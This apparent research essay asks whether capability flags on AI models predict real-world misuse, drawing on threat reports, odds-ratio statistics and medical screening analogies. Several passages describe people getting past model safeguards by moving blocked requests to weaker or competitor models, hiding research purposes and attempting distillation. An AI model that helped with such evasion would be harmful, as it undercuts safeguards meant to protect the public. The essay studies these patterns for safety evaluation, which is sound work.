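The influence operations include nine reported by Anthropic and four from OpenAI's February report. OpenAI added two Chinese operations in June, in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, and one Russian and one Iranian operation in October, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Some may overlap, since one group can use several companies' models.

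A severity threshold for influence operations is hard to set because reach depends on much more than the model. In one Russian-linked operation, a user generated seven posts with a single prompt. Different accounts published six of them, and views per post ranged from 57 to over 150,000. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to the accounts' follower counts. A model's contribution can also be small. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that a fake research centre in the Russian operation published mostly original work by local staff who apparently didn't know who employed them.

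Fraud causes clearer harm, but the developer can seldom observe the losses. OpenAI believes a fake dating service run from Cambodia probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but it based this estimate largely on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT and could not verify their claims. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes another Cambodian network, which OpenAI banned in August, that combined romance fraud with fake investments and police impersonation. Police complaints and bank records could confirm such losses but would rarely identify which model the scammers used.

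Developers have flagged more models for biology than for any other area, but there is almost no documented misuse to test those flags against. Anthropic believes it was the first company to publish evidence of potential misuse for biological weapons, but it does not claim that the scientists in its five cases intended harm. The scientists evaded the company's regional restrictions and hid the purpose of their work, which is suspicious but does not amount to deliberate preparation for an attack.

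More reports might not solve this. Anthropic points out that people with obviously bad intentions are often unsophisticated, while capable ones can make their requests look like ordinary research. Some people may not know what their work is for. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A study that required clear proof of intent would mostly include amateurs, who may choose different models from the people developers worry about most.

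## Why a flag can catch most misused models and still be unspecific

Even if the records of misuse were complete and every model version had comparable scores, the flag might perform much as CVSS did, catching most of the misused versions but also flagging many that nobody misused. Gaps in the records would inflate the number of false alarms, but many of the flagged versions would in fact never have been misused.

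### Thresholds set low on purpose

Failing to flag a dangerous model may contribute to a disaster, while flagging a harmless one mostly inconveniences customers, so developers tend to flag when in doubt. OpenAI labeled GPT-5 High capability in biology as a precaution. According to the *GPT-5* system card, the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is its definition of High. Another developer states in its *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* that it sets its threshold scores "conservatively to err on the side of safety".

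Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes such uncertain cases in biology as a "zone of ambiguity". If few models in this zone are ever seriously misused, most of the flags there will count as false alarms in a case-control study, even though the policy is working as intended.

### Flags on every leading model

Models improve while thresholds mostly stay the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with protections for High cyber capability. Four months later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covered three models, all of which OpenAI treated as High in cyber and in biology and chemistry. One of them was Luna, the fastest and cheapest, so the flag no longer separated OpenAI's flagship from its budget model.

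The same is likely to happen elsewhere. *FUSE* tested 12 models released over 41 months and found that knowledge relevant to biological and chemical harm generally rose with each release in every family. Once every available version is flagged, a flagged model is no more likely to be misused than the average model.

This also limits what a study can learn from recent misuse, because new cases don't make the odds ratio more precise if every version available at the time was flagged. Developers could raise the threshold so that it flags only some versions, or researchers could use the scores themselves, as long as the models still score differently on the tests.

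### What misuse requires besides capability

Misuse also requires somebody who wants to do harm, can get access to the model, has the skill to use it and expects to gain from it. Suppose these conditions are met for only one in ten capable models. Nine in ten flags would then be false alarms, even if the tests measured capability perfectly.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, make this argument about hacking. A risk assessment normally identifies a hazard, then estimates how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A capability test identifies the hazard but provides only part of what is needed to estimate how often it will occur. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them reach many more victims, needs little expertise or helps them avoid detection. The damage depends on who adopts it, whether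 it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it lets more people carry out attacks.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models can write convincing phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. An industry group recorded a sudden drop after March of that year, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain name service. This suggests that the difficulty of writing emails wasn't what held phishing back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply.

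They acknowledge that attackers may have been slow to adopt the technology. That explanation looks more plausible now, because many fraud and hacking groups have since appeared in developers' threat reports.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also wrote 100 questions of the kind an attacker might ask an AI assistant and put them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models answered 90–99% of the questions and got 33–55% right. Despite the high compliance, they rated the risk as only moderate, because the help sped up familiar work without making attacks much cheaper or allowing complete novices to carry them out. The models are now long out of date and the rating is a judgement call, but the example shows how a test result and a risk assessment can differ.

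Lukošiūtė and Swanda propose assessing how likely attackers are to adopt a capability, and how much harm would follow, before building a test for it. They say tests should imitate what attackers do, compare the model with the tools attackers already have, and include costs. In one estimate they cite, AI cost about a thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks both could complete. They also want academic researchers to work more closely with the security teams that see real attacks.

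One objection is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt, so developers should test widely and treat the results as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their framework is incomplete, but reply that researchers can't study everything and need some way to set priorities. The objection is still a good reason not to abandon capability tests because of a case-control study, which can only examine capabilities that attackers have already used.

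### Misuse that needs little capability

Some misuse doesn't need an advanced model, which could lower the flag's sensitivity as well. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on romance scams, identity theft and CEO impersonation. They graded more than 20,000 responses from 1 to 6 for how directly a criminal could use them. Larger and newer models did not consistently provide more help. When the requests sounded innocent, the most helpful model was a small version of Llama 3.1 that had been retrained not to refuse requests. It averaged 3.26, compared with 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model.

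These results reflect safeguards as well as ability. Mai and colleagues tried only simple ways of getting past refusals, so their test doesn't measure what Sonnet 4.5 could have done without its safeguards. Capability probably still matters, because the models that can reason at length gave more help when they reasoned longer. But a scammer doesn't need a flagged model if a small one is good enough.

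A flag's sensitivity depends on the mix of cases. Suppose developers have flagged 60% of available versions, including 90% of those used for demanding attacks. Criminals running simple scams choose without regard to capability, so only 60% of the versions they use are flagged. Sensitivity is then 75% if half the cases are demanding and half are simple, and 66% if four in five are simple. The odds ratio is 6 for demanding attacks alone, 2 for the first mix and 1.3 for the second. In a study with a low severity threshold, flags could therefore seem to barely predict misuse even if they work well for the attacks developers worry about most.

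### What a flag means for one model

Suppose the flag has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 40%, as in the earlier worked example, and people misuse 5% of versions. The 5% is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true base rate. Among 1,000 versions, the numbers would be as follows.

| | Misused | Not misused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 570 | 615 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 380 | 385 |
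| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 45 / 615, or about 7%. Of the 385 unflagged versions, 380, or about 99%, are not misused. That is only a small improvement on declaring every version safe without testing any, which would be right 95% of the time.

A flagged model has a 7.3% probability of misuse and an unflagged model 1.3%, compared with an average of 5%. The flag is therefore better at identifying models that need less attention than at identifying dangerous ones. The next table shows how these probabilities change with the base rate.

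| Base rate | Chance of misuse if flagged | Chance of misuse if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 7.3% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 27% | 6% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% |

The base rate can't come from the study sample, because the researchers set the share of cases when they choose how many controls to draw. In the worked example, they drew two controls per case, so cases made up a third of the sample. Of the 42 flagged versions in that sample, 18 (43%) were misused, compared with 7% of flagged versions at the real base rate.

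Medical researchers run into the same problem. *BIMS-GA*, a 2026 study of a test for pancreatic cancer, used a sample with a deliberately high share of tumours, and 90% of positive results were correct. If only 10% of the people tested had the disease, 46% would be correct, and at 5% only 29% would be. As the disease becomes rarer, the share of negative results that are correct rises from 87% to 99%, so the test is better suited to ruling out cancer than to confirming it. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 7.7, whereas our hypothetical flag multiplies the odds of misuse by only 1.5.

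Researchers would need to estimate the base rate separately, by counting how many of the versions available during the study were misused. The estimate would apply only to one harm area, one period and one severity threshold. It would probably be too low because some misuse goes undocumented, so a range would reflect the uncertainty better than a single figure.

### Strong odds ratios and weak classification

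The flag in this example has an odds ratio of 6, which most epidemiologists would consider a strong association. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005), in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio*, the working-paper version of an article published in 2004, explain why this doesn't make it a good classifier. If *s* is the sensitivity and *p* the specificity, then

odds ratio = (*s* / (1 − *s*)) × (*p* / (1 − *p*)).

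Many combinations of *s* and *p* give the same odds ratio. With an odds ratio of 3, a test that raises false alarms for 10% of controls finds only 25% of cases, and one that finds 80% of cases raises false alarms for almost 60% of controls. With an odds ratio of 6, the first test finds 40% of cases, and the second raises false alarms for 40% of controls. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* shows that a genetic marker finding 80% of cases wrongly labels 29% of controls if its odds ratio is 10, and 7% if its odds ratio is 50.

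Doll and Hill's data on smoking are an extreme example. Among men, smoking had an odds ratio of 14 for lung cancer, but as a test for the disease it would have had a specificity of only 4%. A flag could likewise be strongly associated with misuse and still be of little use for picking out the misused models.

Developers can trade sensitivity for specificity by moving the threshold. For the next table, we assume that capability scores follow bell curves with the same spread among misused and other versions, and that misused versions score about one standard deviation higher on average. The base rate is again 5%.

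| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Odds ratio | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 40% | 6.0 | 7% |
| Medium | 78% | 60% | 5.3 | 9% |
| High | 40% | 90% | 6.0 | 17% |

The odds ratio is nearly the same at both thresholds, but the low threshold misses one misused version in ten and the high threshold misses six in ten. A reader who saw only the odds ratio could not tell them apart. Pepe and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the whole curve of possible trade-offs, called the ROC curve. A study of AI models could do this only with comparable numerical scores, because a yes-or-no flag gives a single point on the curve.

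Changing the threshold can't make a weak test strong. Pepe and colleagues consider a continuous marker for which the odds of disease rise sixteenfold with each two-standard-deviation increase. Even then, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of controls misses over 40% of cases. To do better, developers need a more informative score or additional information.

### From capability results to estimates of risk

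In the GovAI report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tried to convert test results into estimates of harm from attacks in which individuals or groups of up to five people try to start an epidemic. Righetti's model has six inputs: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a suitable virus, the share who could also carry out the rest of the plan, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack would start an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it did.

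In the main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of people with a STEM bachelor's degree to make a virus as complex as influenza. It also helps them produce attack plans that an expert panel would judge satisfactory. Righetti assumes that nobody adds further safeguards. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates.

| | Baseline | With the AI capabilities |
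|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out such an attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year, Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Chance of an epidemic per year, reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold. This is because most of the newly capable people have less training than a biology PhD, and Righetti assumes they are less likely to attempt an attack. In the model, the effects of capability and intent also depend on each other. If the laboratory success rate among people with bachelor's degrees rises to 10% and nothing else changes, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only the share of people willing to attack rises, to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000.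 If both rise, they exceed 100,000.

The estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%. The reviewers saw a draft of Righetti's reasoning before giving their estimates, so their broad agreement is weaker support than if they had worked independently.

Similar methods exist for cyber risk. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts estimate what each of five levels of benchmark performance would mean for an attack, discuss their answers and estimate again. In an earlier workshop, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), one group of experts thought that solving complex capture-the-flag tasks would give criminals a significant advantage, while another group considering the same test was more cautious. The researchers suggest that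 the greatest uncertainty may be about which measurements matter in real use.

A case-control study could help settle such disagreements in cyber, where there are enough attacks to study, but it can do much less for biology. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cyber experts can draw on decades of incident data, while biology experts have to reason about attacks that have never happened.

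### The case for a sensitive flag

Righetti's figures also support the best defence of unspecific flags. Suppose a single model caused the whole increase in risk. In a typical year there would be about a 99% chance that nobody used it to start an epidemic, and its flag would then count as a false alarm in a case-control study. Yet the flag would have correctly identified a model that added 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at about $100 billion. Safeguards that prevented only a tenth of that harm would still be worth $10 billion a year.

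On this view, a flag works like a screening test. A positive result leads to precautions without predicting that somebody will misuse that particular model. A low positive predictive value is acceptable if the precautions impose little burden, just as it makes sense to wear a seat belt on thousands of journeys that end safely. Righetti makes a similar comparison, arguing that society made cars safer by requiring seat belts instead of banning cars.

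Case-control studies also normally count every case equally. A flag that caught nine minor frauds and missed one epidemic would have a sensitivity of 90%, while one that caught only the epidemic would have 10%, even though the epidemic was the most important case to catch. A record of ordinary misuse may therefore be of very little help in judging whether the threshold is in the right place for rare catastrophes.

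Pepe and colleagues lend the defence some support by pointing out that a marker too weak to classify individuals can still identify a group in which prevention is more worthwhile. In the table of 1,000 versions, the flagged group has 5.6 times the risk of the unflagged group, which could be a good reason to concentrate safeguards on it.

But they also warn that screening large numbers of healthy people is affordable and acceptable only if it produces very few false alarms. The precautions that follow a flag can also do harm. Classifiers block legitimate research, as Anthropic acknowledged when it loosened the biology safeguards on Fable 5, and withholding a model denies its benefits to nearly everybody. The defence is therefore much stronger for monitoring and account checks than for keeping a model off the market.

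Developers don't have to attach all these measures to a single threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a forum post, proposes keeping thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on which obstacles to an attack a model removes. Developers could then respond to weak evidence with light measures and reserve the burdensome ones for strong evidence.

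### Weighing misses against false alarms

Whether a sensitive flag is worthwhile depends on what misses and precautions cost. Let *H* be the average harm that safeguards would prevent on a model that somebody would otherwise misuse, and *C* the cost of putting those safeguards on one model. If *q* is the probability of misuse given everything known about a model, its developer should apply the safeguards when

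*q* × *H* > *C*.

For a flag with sensitivity *s*, specificity *p* and base rate *r*, the expected cost per model is

*r*(1 − *s*)*H* + (*rs* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*))*C*.

The first part is the harm from misused models that the flag misses, and the second is the cost of safeguards on all flagged models, including those nobody would have misused.

With the figures used above, flagging at the low threshold is better than protecting no models if *H* is more than about 14 times *C* (615 / 45). If *H* is more than 77 times *C* (385 / 5), protecting every model is better still, because even the small risk among unflagged models justifies the expense. The flag is useful only between those limits. The next table compares five policies for 1,000 versions, counting the cost of safeguards on one version as 1.

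| Policy | Misused versions missed | Versions flagged | Cost if *H* = 10 | *H* = 20 | *H* = 50 | *H* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect none | 50 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| High threshold | 30 | 115 | **415** | 715 | 1,615 | 3,115 |
| Medium threshold | 11 | 419 | 529 | **639** | 969 | 1,519 |
| Low threshold | 5 | 615 | 665 | 715 | **865** | 1,115 |
| Protect all | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | **1,000** |

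The best option differs between columns, although the capability test is the same in all of them. People who agree on every number in a case-control study could therefore still disagree about the threshold if they disagree about *H* and *C*. Somebody mainly concerned about fraud may prefer the high threshold, while somebody concerned about epidemics may want to protect every model.

Uncertainty about *H* can span the whole table. The top of Righetti's range for the chance of an epidemic is more than 80 times the bottom, and a tenfold rise in *H* is enough to change the best policy from a high threshold to protecting everything. *C* is easier to measure and reduce. Developers know how many harmless requests their classifiers block, and a more precise classifier would make a low threshold easier to justify.

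The rule also shows a weakness in the argument from catastrophe. If the possible harm is large enough, the best policy is to protect every model, and the capability test no longer affects the decision. Defenders of a flag need to show that the harm is in the middle range, large enough to justify safeguards on flagged models but not on unflagged ones.

### Which predictors to add

For software vulnerabilities, information about attackers' tools and activity improved predictions far more than another measure of severity would have. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that capability thresholds alone may miss how people could use a system after its release. Several kinds of information might supplement capability scores the way exploit availability supplemented CVSS.

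| Predictor | Why it might help | When it is known |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of safeguards | Attackers may avoid models that refuse | Before release |
| Cost compared with attackers' current methods | Cheaper tools are more attractive | Roughly, before release |
| Copies with the safeguards removed | Anyone can use the model's full abilities | Usually after release |
| Criminal tools built on the model | Attackers need less skill | After release |
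| Amount of use | More users means more opportunity | After release |

Safeguards are a promising candidate because they vary widely between models of similar ability. In *FUSE*, two models with almost identical scores for hazardous knowledge differed by about 30 points out of 100 in how well they resisted repeated attempts to get harmful help. In tests by Mai and colleagues, the two models with their safeguards removed gave ready-to-use criminal material, or something more advanced, in 22.5% of responses, compared with 5.6% across all the tests.

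Criminal tools built on a model are probably the closest equivalent to exploit kits. Somebody has already done the difficult work, and the tool's existence shows that criminals expect to profit from it. But like many of the inputs to EPSS, such a tool appears only after release, so it can't help a developer decide whether to release the model, though it could help them decide when to tighten safeguards on a model already in use. Researchers would have to record the tool before the misuse event, or they might use evidence of an attack to predict the same attack.

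A new predictor can be strongly associated with misuse and still improve detection very little. Pepe and colleagues give an example from pancreatic cancer, where a second blood marker had a statistically significant odds ratio of 2.54 after adjustment for the first. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the first marker alone detected 68% of cancers, and the two together detected 71%. Researchers should judge additions to a capability score by how many more misused versions they detect at the same false-alarm rate.

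## How safeguards on flagged models distort the comparison

When developers flag a model, they usually add safeguards, which prevent some of the misuse that would otherwise have happened. In a case-control study, a model whose safeguards prevented misuse then counts as a false alarm, just like a flagged model that nobody ever wanted to misuse. More effective safeguards therefore make the flag seem worse at predicting misuse, even if the records are complete and the capability tests are perfect.

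### When doctors act on a prediction

Medical researchers have studied the same problem. If a doctor learns that a patient is likely to have a heart attack and prescribes a cholesterol-lowering drug, the drug may prevent the heart attack and make a correct warning look like a mistake.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically when this happens. It measures accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to someone who goes on to have the outcome than to someone who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Suppose doctors used to treat nobody, and then start treating the patients a model scores as high-risk. If there are only two groups of patients, as the analysis assumes, a fall in the AUC then means that the new policy helped, because the high-risk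 patients now do almost as well as everyone else. A hospital would be wrong to drop the model because its AUC fell.

Researchers can't apply this result directly to AI because it requires a measurement from before treatment began, and developers seldom release a flagged model without safeguards.

Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, estimated the size of the effect with simulations. They built a sound risk model from 1,000 simulated people who received no treatment, then tested it on 1,000 others, about half of whom received a treatment that halved their odds of the outcome. They repeated this 10,000 times. The table gives the average AUC.

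| Who received treatment | If nobody had been treated | Treatment ignored | Treated people left out | Left out, with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People chosen at random | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| High-risk people more often | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Nearly everyone above a fixed risk | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Weighting lets untreated people stand in for similar people who received treatment. If three-quarters of the people at a certain level of risk were treated, each person in the remaining quarter counts four times. This only works if some people at every level of risk go untreated. Hardly any high-risk people in the last row went untreated, and weighting gave a worse answer than ignoring the treatment. Flagged AI models resemble the high-risk people in that row, because nearly all of them get safeguards.

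It can be hard to tell a poor prediction from one that looks wrong because people acted on it. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals have used. In a test at a large academic centre, it had an AUC of 0.63 and missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that results like these may look worse because staff acted on the warnings. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because if the system had really detected 60% of cases, staff would have had to prevent two-thirds of those for its measured sensitivity to fall to one-third.

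Acting on a prediction can also make it look more accurate than it is. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a patient with severe lung failure whose chance of survival a model puts at 9%. The hospital doesn't offer its artificial lung to patients with a chance below 10%, so the patient dies, and the death seems to confirm the prediction. A flag could have a similar effect if criminals learned about a model's abilities from it.

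### A correct flag that looks wrong

Suppose there are 100 flagged and 100 unflagged models. Without safeguards, people would misuse 40 of the flagged models and 10 of the unflagged ones. The developers then protect the flagged models so well that people misuse only 4 of them. Some attackers give up, but others switch to unflagged models, so people misuse 20 of those instead of 10. The table also includes two intermediate situations in which nobody switches.

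| Situation | Flagged models misused | Unflagged models misused | Total | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 40 | 10 | 50 | 6.0 |
| Safeguards protect three in four, nobody switches | 10 | 10 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Safeguards protect nine in ten, nobody switches | 4 | 10 | 14 | 0.38 |
| Safeguards protect nine in ten, some attackers switch | 4 | 20 | 24 | 0.17 |

The last odds ratio is (4 × 80) / (96 × 20), or about 0.17. The apparent sensitivity of the flag has fallen from 80% to 17%, and its positive predictive value from 40% to 4%. The tests identified the right models, and the response to the flags cut the number of misused models by about half, but someone who saw only these figures might conclude that capability tests pick out the safest models.

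The second row may be the most misleading because its odds ratio of 1 looks like an ordinary negative result, while an odds ratio of 0.17 would make most researchers suspicious.

When safeguards on flagged models turn attackers away, some switch to unflagged models. This displacement adds to the misuse of unflagged models, so researchers can't treat that misuse as what would happen without safeguards. Medical studies rarely have this problem. Giving one patient a drug doesn't cause a heart attack in another, so researchers can still learn from untreated patients what happens without the drug.

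The study therefore estimates the combined effect of the flag and everything the developer did in response. This may be enough for a company that wants to know which models now on sale are being used by criminals. A developer deciding whether to protect its next model needs to know how much misuse the model would attract without protection, which the odds ratio of 6 measures in this example. A government deciding whether to require flags and safeguards needs to know that the number of misused models fell from 50 to 24. Comparing flagged with unflagged models can't show that fall, because the safeguards changed the figures for both groups.

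### Which Claude models people misused

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 looks much like the last row of the table. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas ranging from hacking to conventional weapons. The people involved used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving Fable or a Mythos-class model was one of illicit distillation, in which a company secretly harvests a model's answers to train its own. Distillation may not count as misuse in this study, since copying a model isn't necessarily preparation for harm.

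The clearest evidence of displacement also concerns distillation, and it includes the reason people switched models, which investigators rarely learn. Zhipu, the Chinese company also called Z.ai, tried to copy the cyber skills of leading American models, starting with Fable. Fable's safeguards degraded its attempts, and Zhipu eventually gave up on Fable. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker. They were right about Opus 4.6, which has no safeguards that block cyber requests, as Anthropic acknowledged when it launched Fable 5.

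In a similar case in biology, Anthropic discovered in May 2026 that a researcher in a country it doesn't serve had spent weeks using Claude for work on how avian influenza adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this subject on the stronger models, so the researcher did all of the work on Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, on Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these two models gave mostly clerical help, and much less than a more capable model would have.

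Anthropic had not flagged Sonnet 4 for biology. If a study counted this case as misuse, even though no one had established an intent to harm, it would record the misuse under an unflagged model. But the researcher was using Sonnet 4 because of the safeguards on stronger models.

Attackers can also switch to another company's model. One platform gave dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. After Claude's classifiers blocked some of the scientists' requests, the platform's developers began sending sensitive ones to a competitor's model. They also wrote a test to check that these requests didn't reach Claude.

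But safeguards don't push every worrying biology project onto weaker models. A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic had flagged Opus 5 for biology, but its classifiers did not block the work, which focused on weakening a virus and could have had legitimate uses. Two other projects, on venoms and toxins, also went ahead largely unimpeded. Anthropic says its classifiers are meant to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop scientists from studying new compounds.

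The Opus 5 case also shows that dividing the report's models into flagged and unflagged is too simple. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 carry the same biology flag as Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable, so the flag alone can't explain why Fable is absent from the biology cases. Fable is more capable than either Opus model and has stronger safeguards.

### Other reasons for Fable's clean record

Fable 5 was available for only about 65 days, or roughly a quarter of the period in the report, because Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, withdrew it on 12 June and brought it back on 1 July. If an equally appealing model would have appeared in four cases over the whole period, we would expect Fable to appear in only one, with about a 37% chance of none. The influenza researcher was already using weaker models in May, before Fable's release, so safeguards on Anthropic's earlier models must have been the reason.

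People probably also used Fable less than the other models. It cost more than most of them, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it during its first week back and then had to pay extra. Without each model's usage volume, nobody outside the company can tell how many cases to expect.

Detection could distort the comparison in either direction. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, which should make misuse easier to find, whereas the virologists' platform reached Claude through a service that kept no data. But when Fable's classifiers block a request, a weaker model answers it (Opus 4.8 at launch, Opus 5 by August), so an attacker who chose Fable could appear in the logs as an Opus user. Anthropic said at launch that this fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the share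 is probably much higher for attackers' sessions.

The report is good evidence that safeguards made some people switch models. It can't show how many switched, how many gave up, or how much people would have misused Fable without its safeguards.

### Limits on access

Restricting access is also a treatment, and often a stronger one than a classifier. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small group of cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also started as a limited preview in June, after the US government allowed it. If the most capable models always start this way, there will be little misuse of them in their first weeks, whatever their capabilities.

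Anthropic describes a group of Russian-speaking extortionists who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model before its release, all of which failed. A study that counts only successful misuse would miss this evidence that new models attract attackers.

The withdrawal in June was an extreme case. Fortune (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that its other models stayed available. Anyone who had been misusing Fable could therefore have moved to Opus the same day. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos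 5 after the government approved it on 26 June.

If a developer withdraws a model completely, researchers can remove it from the list of possible controls for the dates it was unavailable. Restricted previews are harder to handle, because the model is available but only to people the developer has vetted. A low rate of misuse among them is weak evidence of how much misuse there would be if the public had access.

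The timing of a withdrawal isn't random either. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, when the risk of misuse might have been unusually high. Anthropic says the risk wasn't high, because its own tests found that several less capable models could produce the same results. Either way, comparing the weeks with and without Fable would mix the effect of the withdrawal with the effect of whatever prompted it.

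### Comparing models with similar safeguards

To separate the flag from the safeguards it prompts, researchers could compare flagged and unflagged models whose safeguards are equally strong. They could measure strength by how much effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes how testers can estimate this effort for each safeguard separately and then combine the results. A further model estimates how much this effort would discourage real attackers, but the estimate depends on assumptions about who they are.

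The main limit is that many comparisons would lack either flagged or unflagged models. If every flagged model has strong safeguards and every unflagged model has weak ones, no flagged model can be compared with an unflagged one that has similar safeguards. Weighting failed in the medical simulations for the same reason. Cyber may offer more variety in safeguards than biology, since Opus 4.6 has no blocking safeguards for cyber while Fable has very strict ones.

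Displacement would distort even a well-matched comparison. In the invented example, suppose that a few flagged models had weak safeguards and people still misused 40% of them. If attackers blocked by the other flagged models switched to unflagged ones and raised the misuse rate there to 20%, the odds ratio would be (40 × 80) / (60 × 20), or about 2.7 instead of 6. Attackers might also switch to the weakly protected flagged models, which would raise the estimate again by an unknown amount.

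Researchers could instead correct the result using an estimate of how well the safeguards work. If they knew that safeguards protected 90% of the flagged models that people would otherwise have misused, they could divide the observed 4% by 0.1 to recover the original 40%. But an estimate of 80% would give a misuse risk of 20%, and an estimate of 95% would give a risk of 80%. Even if the researchers knew the original 10% risk for unflagged models, the corrected odds ratio would be 2.25 with the lower estimate and 36 with the higher one. Today's safeguard tests are unlikely to be precise enough for this correction.

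### Comparing open-weight models

Safeguards matter much less for open-weight models, because users can remove them. Comparing highly capable open models with less capable ones should therefore come closer to measuring the effect of capability alone.

These models have too few flags and misuse records. They would also be an unrepresentative group, because a developer that finds a dangerous capability may decide not to release the weights.

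Safeguards on closed models may also increase misuse of the most capable open models, because attackers who are blocked from closed models probably prefer them. Capability would then seem to attract more misuse than it would without safeguards.

### Counting attempts as well as successes

A blocked request still shows which model the attacker wanted. In the invented example, suppose attackers tried to misuse 40 flagged and 10 unflagged models before safeguards made any attacker switch models. Counting these attempts would give the original odds ratio of 6, even though attackers succeeded in misusing only 4 of the flagged models. Researchers would have to record the model the attacker first requested, not the one that answered after a fallback.

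However, attackers who know about the safeguards may not try at all. Zhipu stopped targeting Fable, and the virologists' platform kept sensitive requests away from Claude. If such knowledge reduced the share of flagged models with a recorded attempt to 20%, and the share for unflagged models was also 20% because some attackers had switched to them, the odds ratio would be 1.

Misuse attempts are also much easier to record on a model with classifiers, but most requests that classifiers flag are not misuse attempts. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology requests blocked, so its early logs must contain many requests from students and doctors. Investigators would need to review the blocked requests. They would also need to count people or organizations instead of messages, because one sender can account for many messages. In one distillation case, a single company sent more than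 12,000 requests to find out which tricks worked.

### Using changes in safeguards over time

Researchers could also follow one model as its safeguards change. Its underlying capabilities stay the same, so a change in misuse is more likely to come from the safeguards. If misuse of other models rose at the same time, that would suggest that some misusers had switched to them.

The changes so far are not ideal for this purpose. Fable returned on 1 July with a stricter cyber classifier, but it had been on sale for only three days before that, which is far too short for a comparison. Anthropic loosened Fable's biology classifier on 7 August but kept dual-use research blocked, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains, so the change should have had little effect on serious misuse. It could still serve as a check on the method, because a sharp rise in documented biology misuse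 afterwards would probably have another cause, such as more users or better detection.

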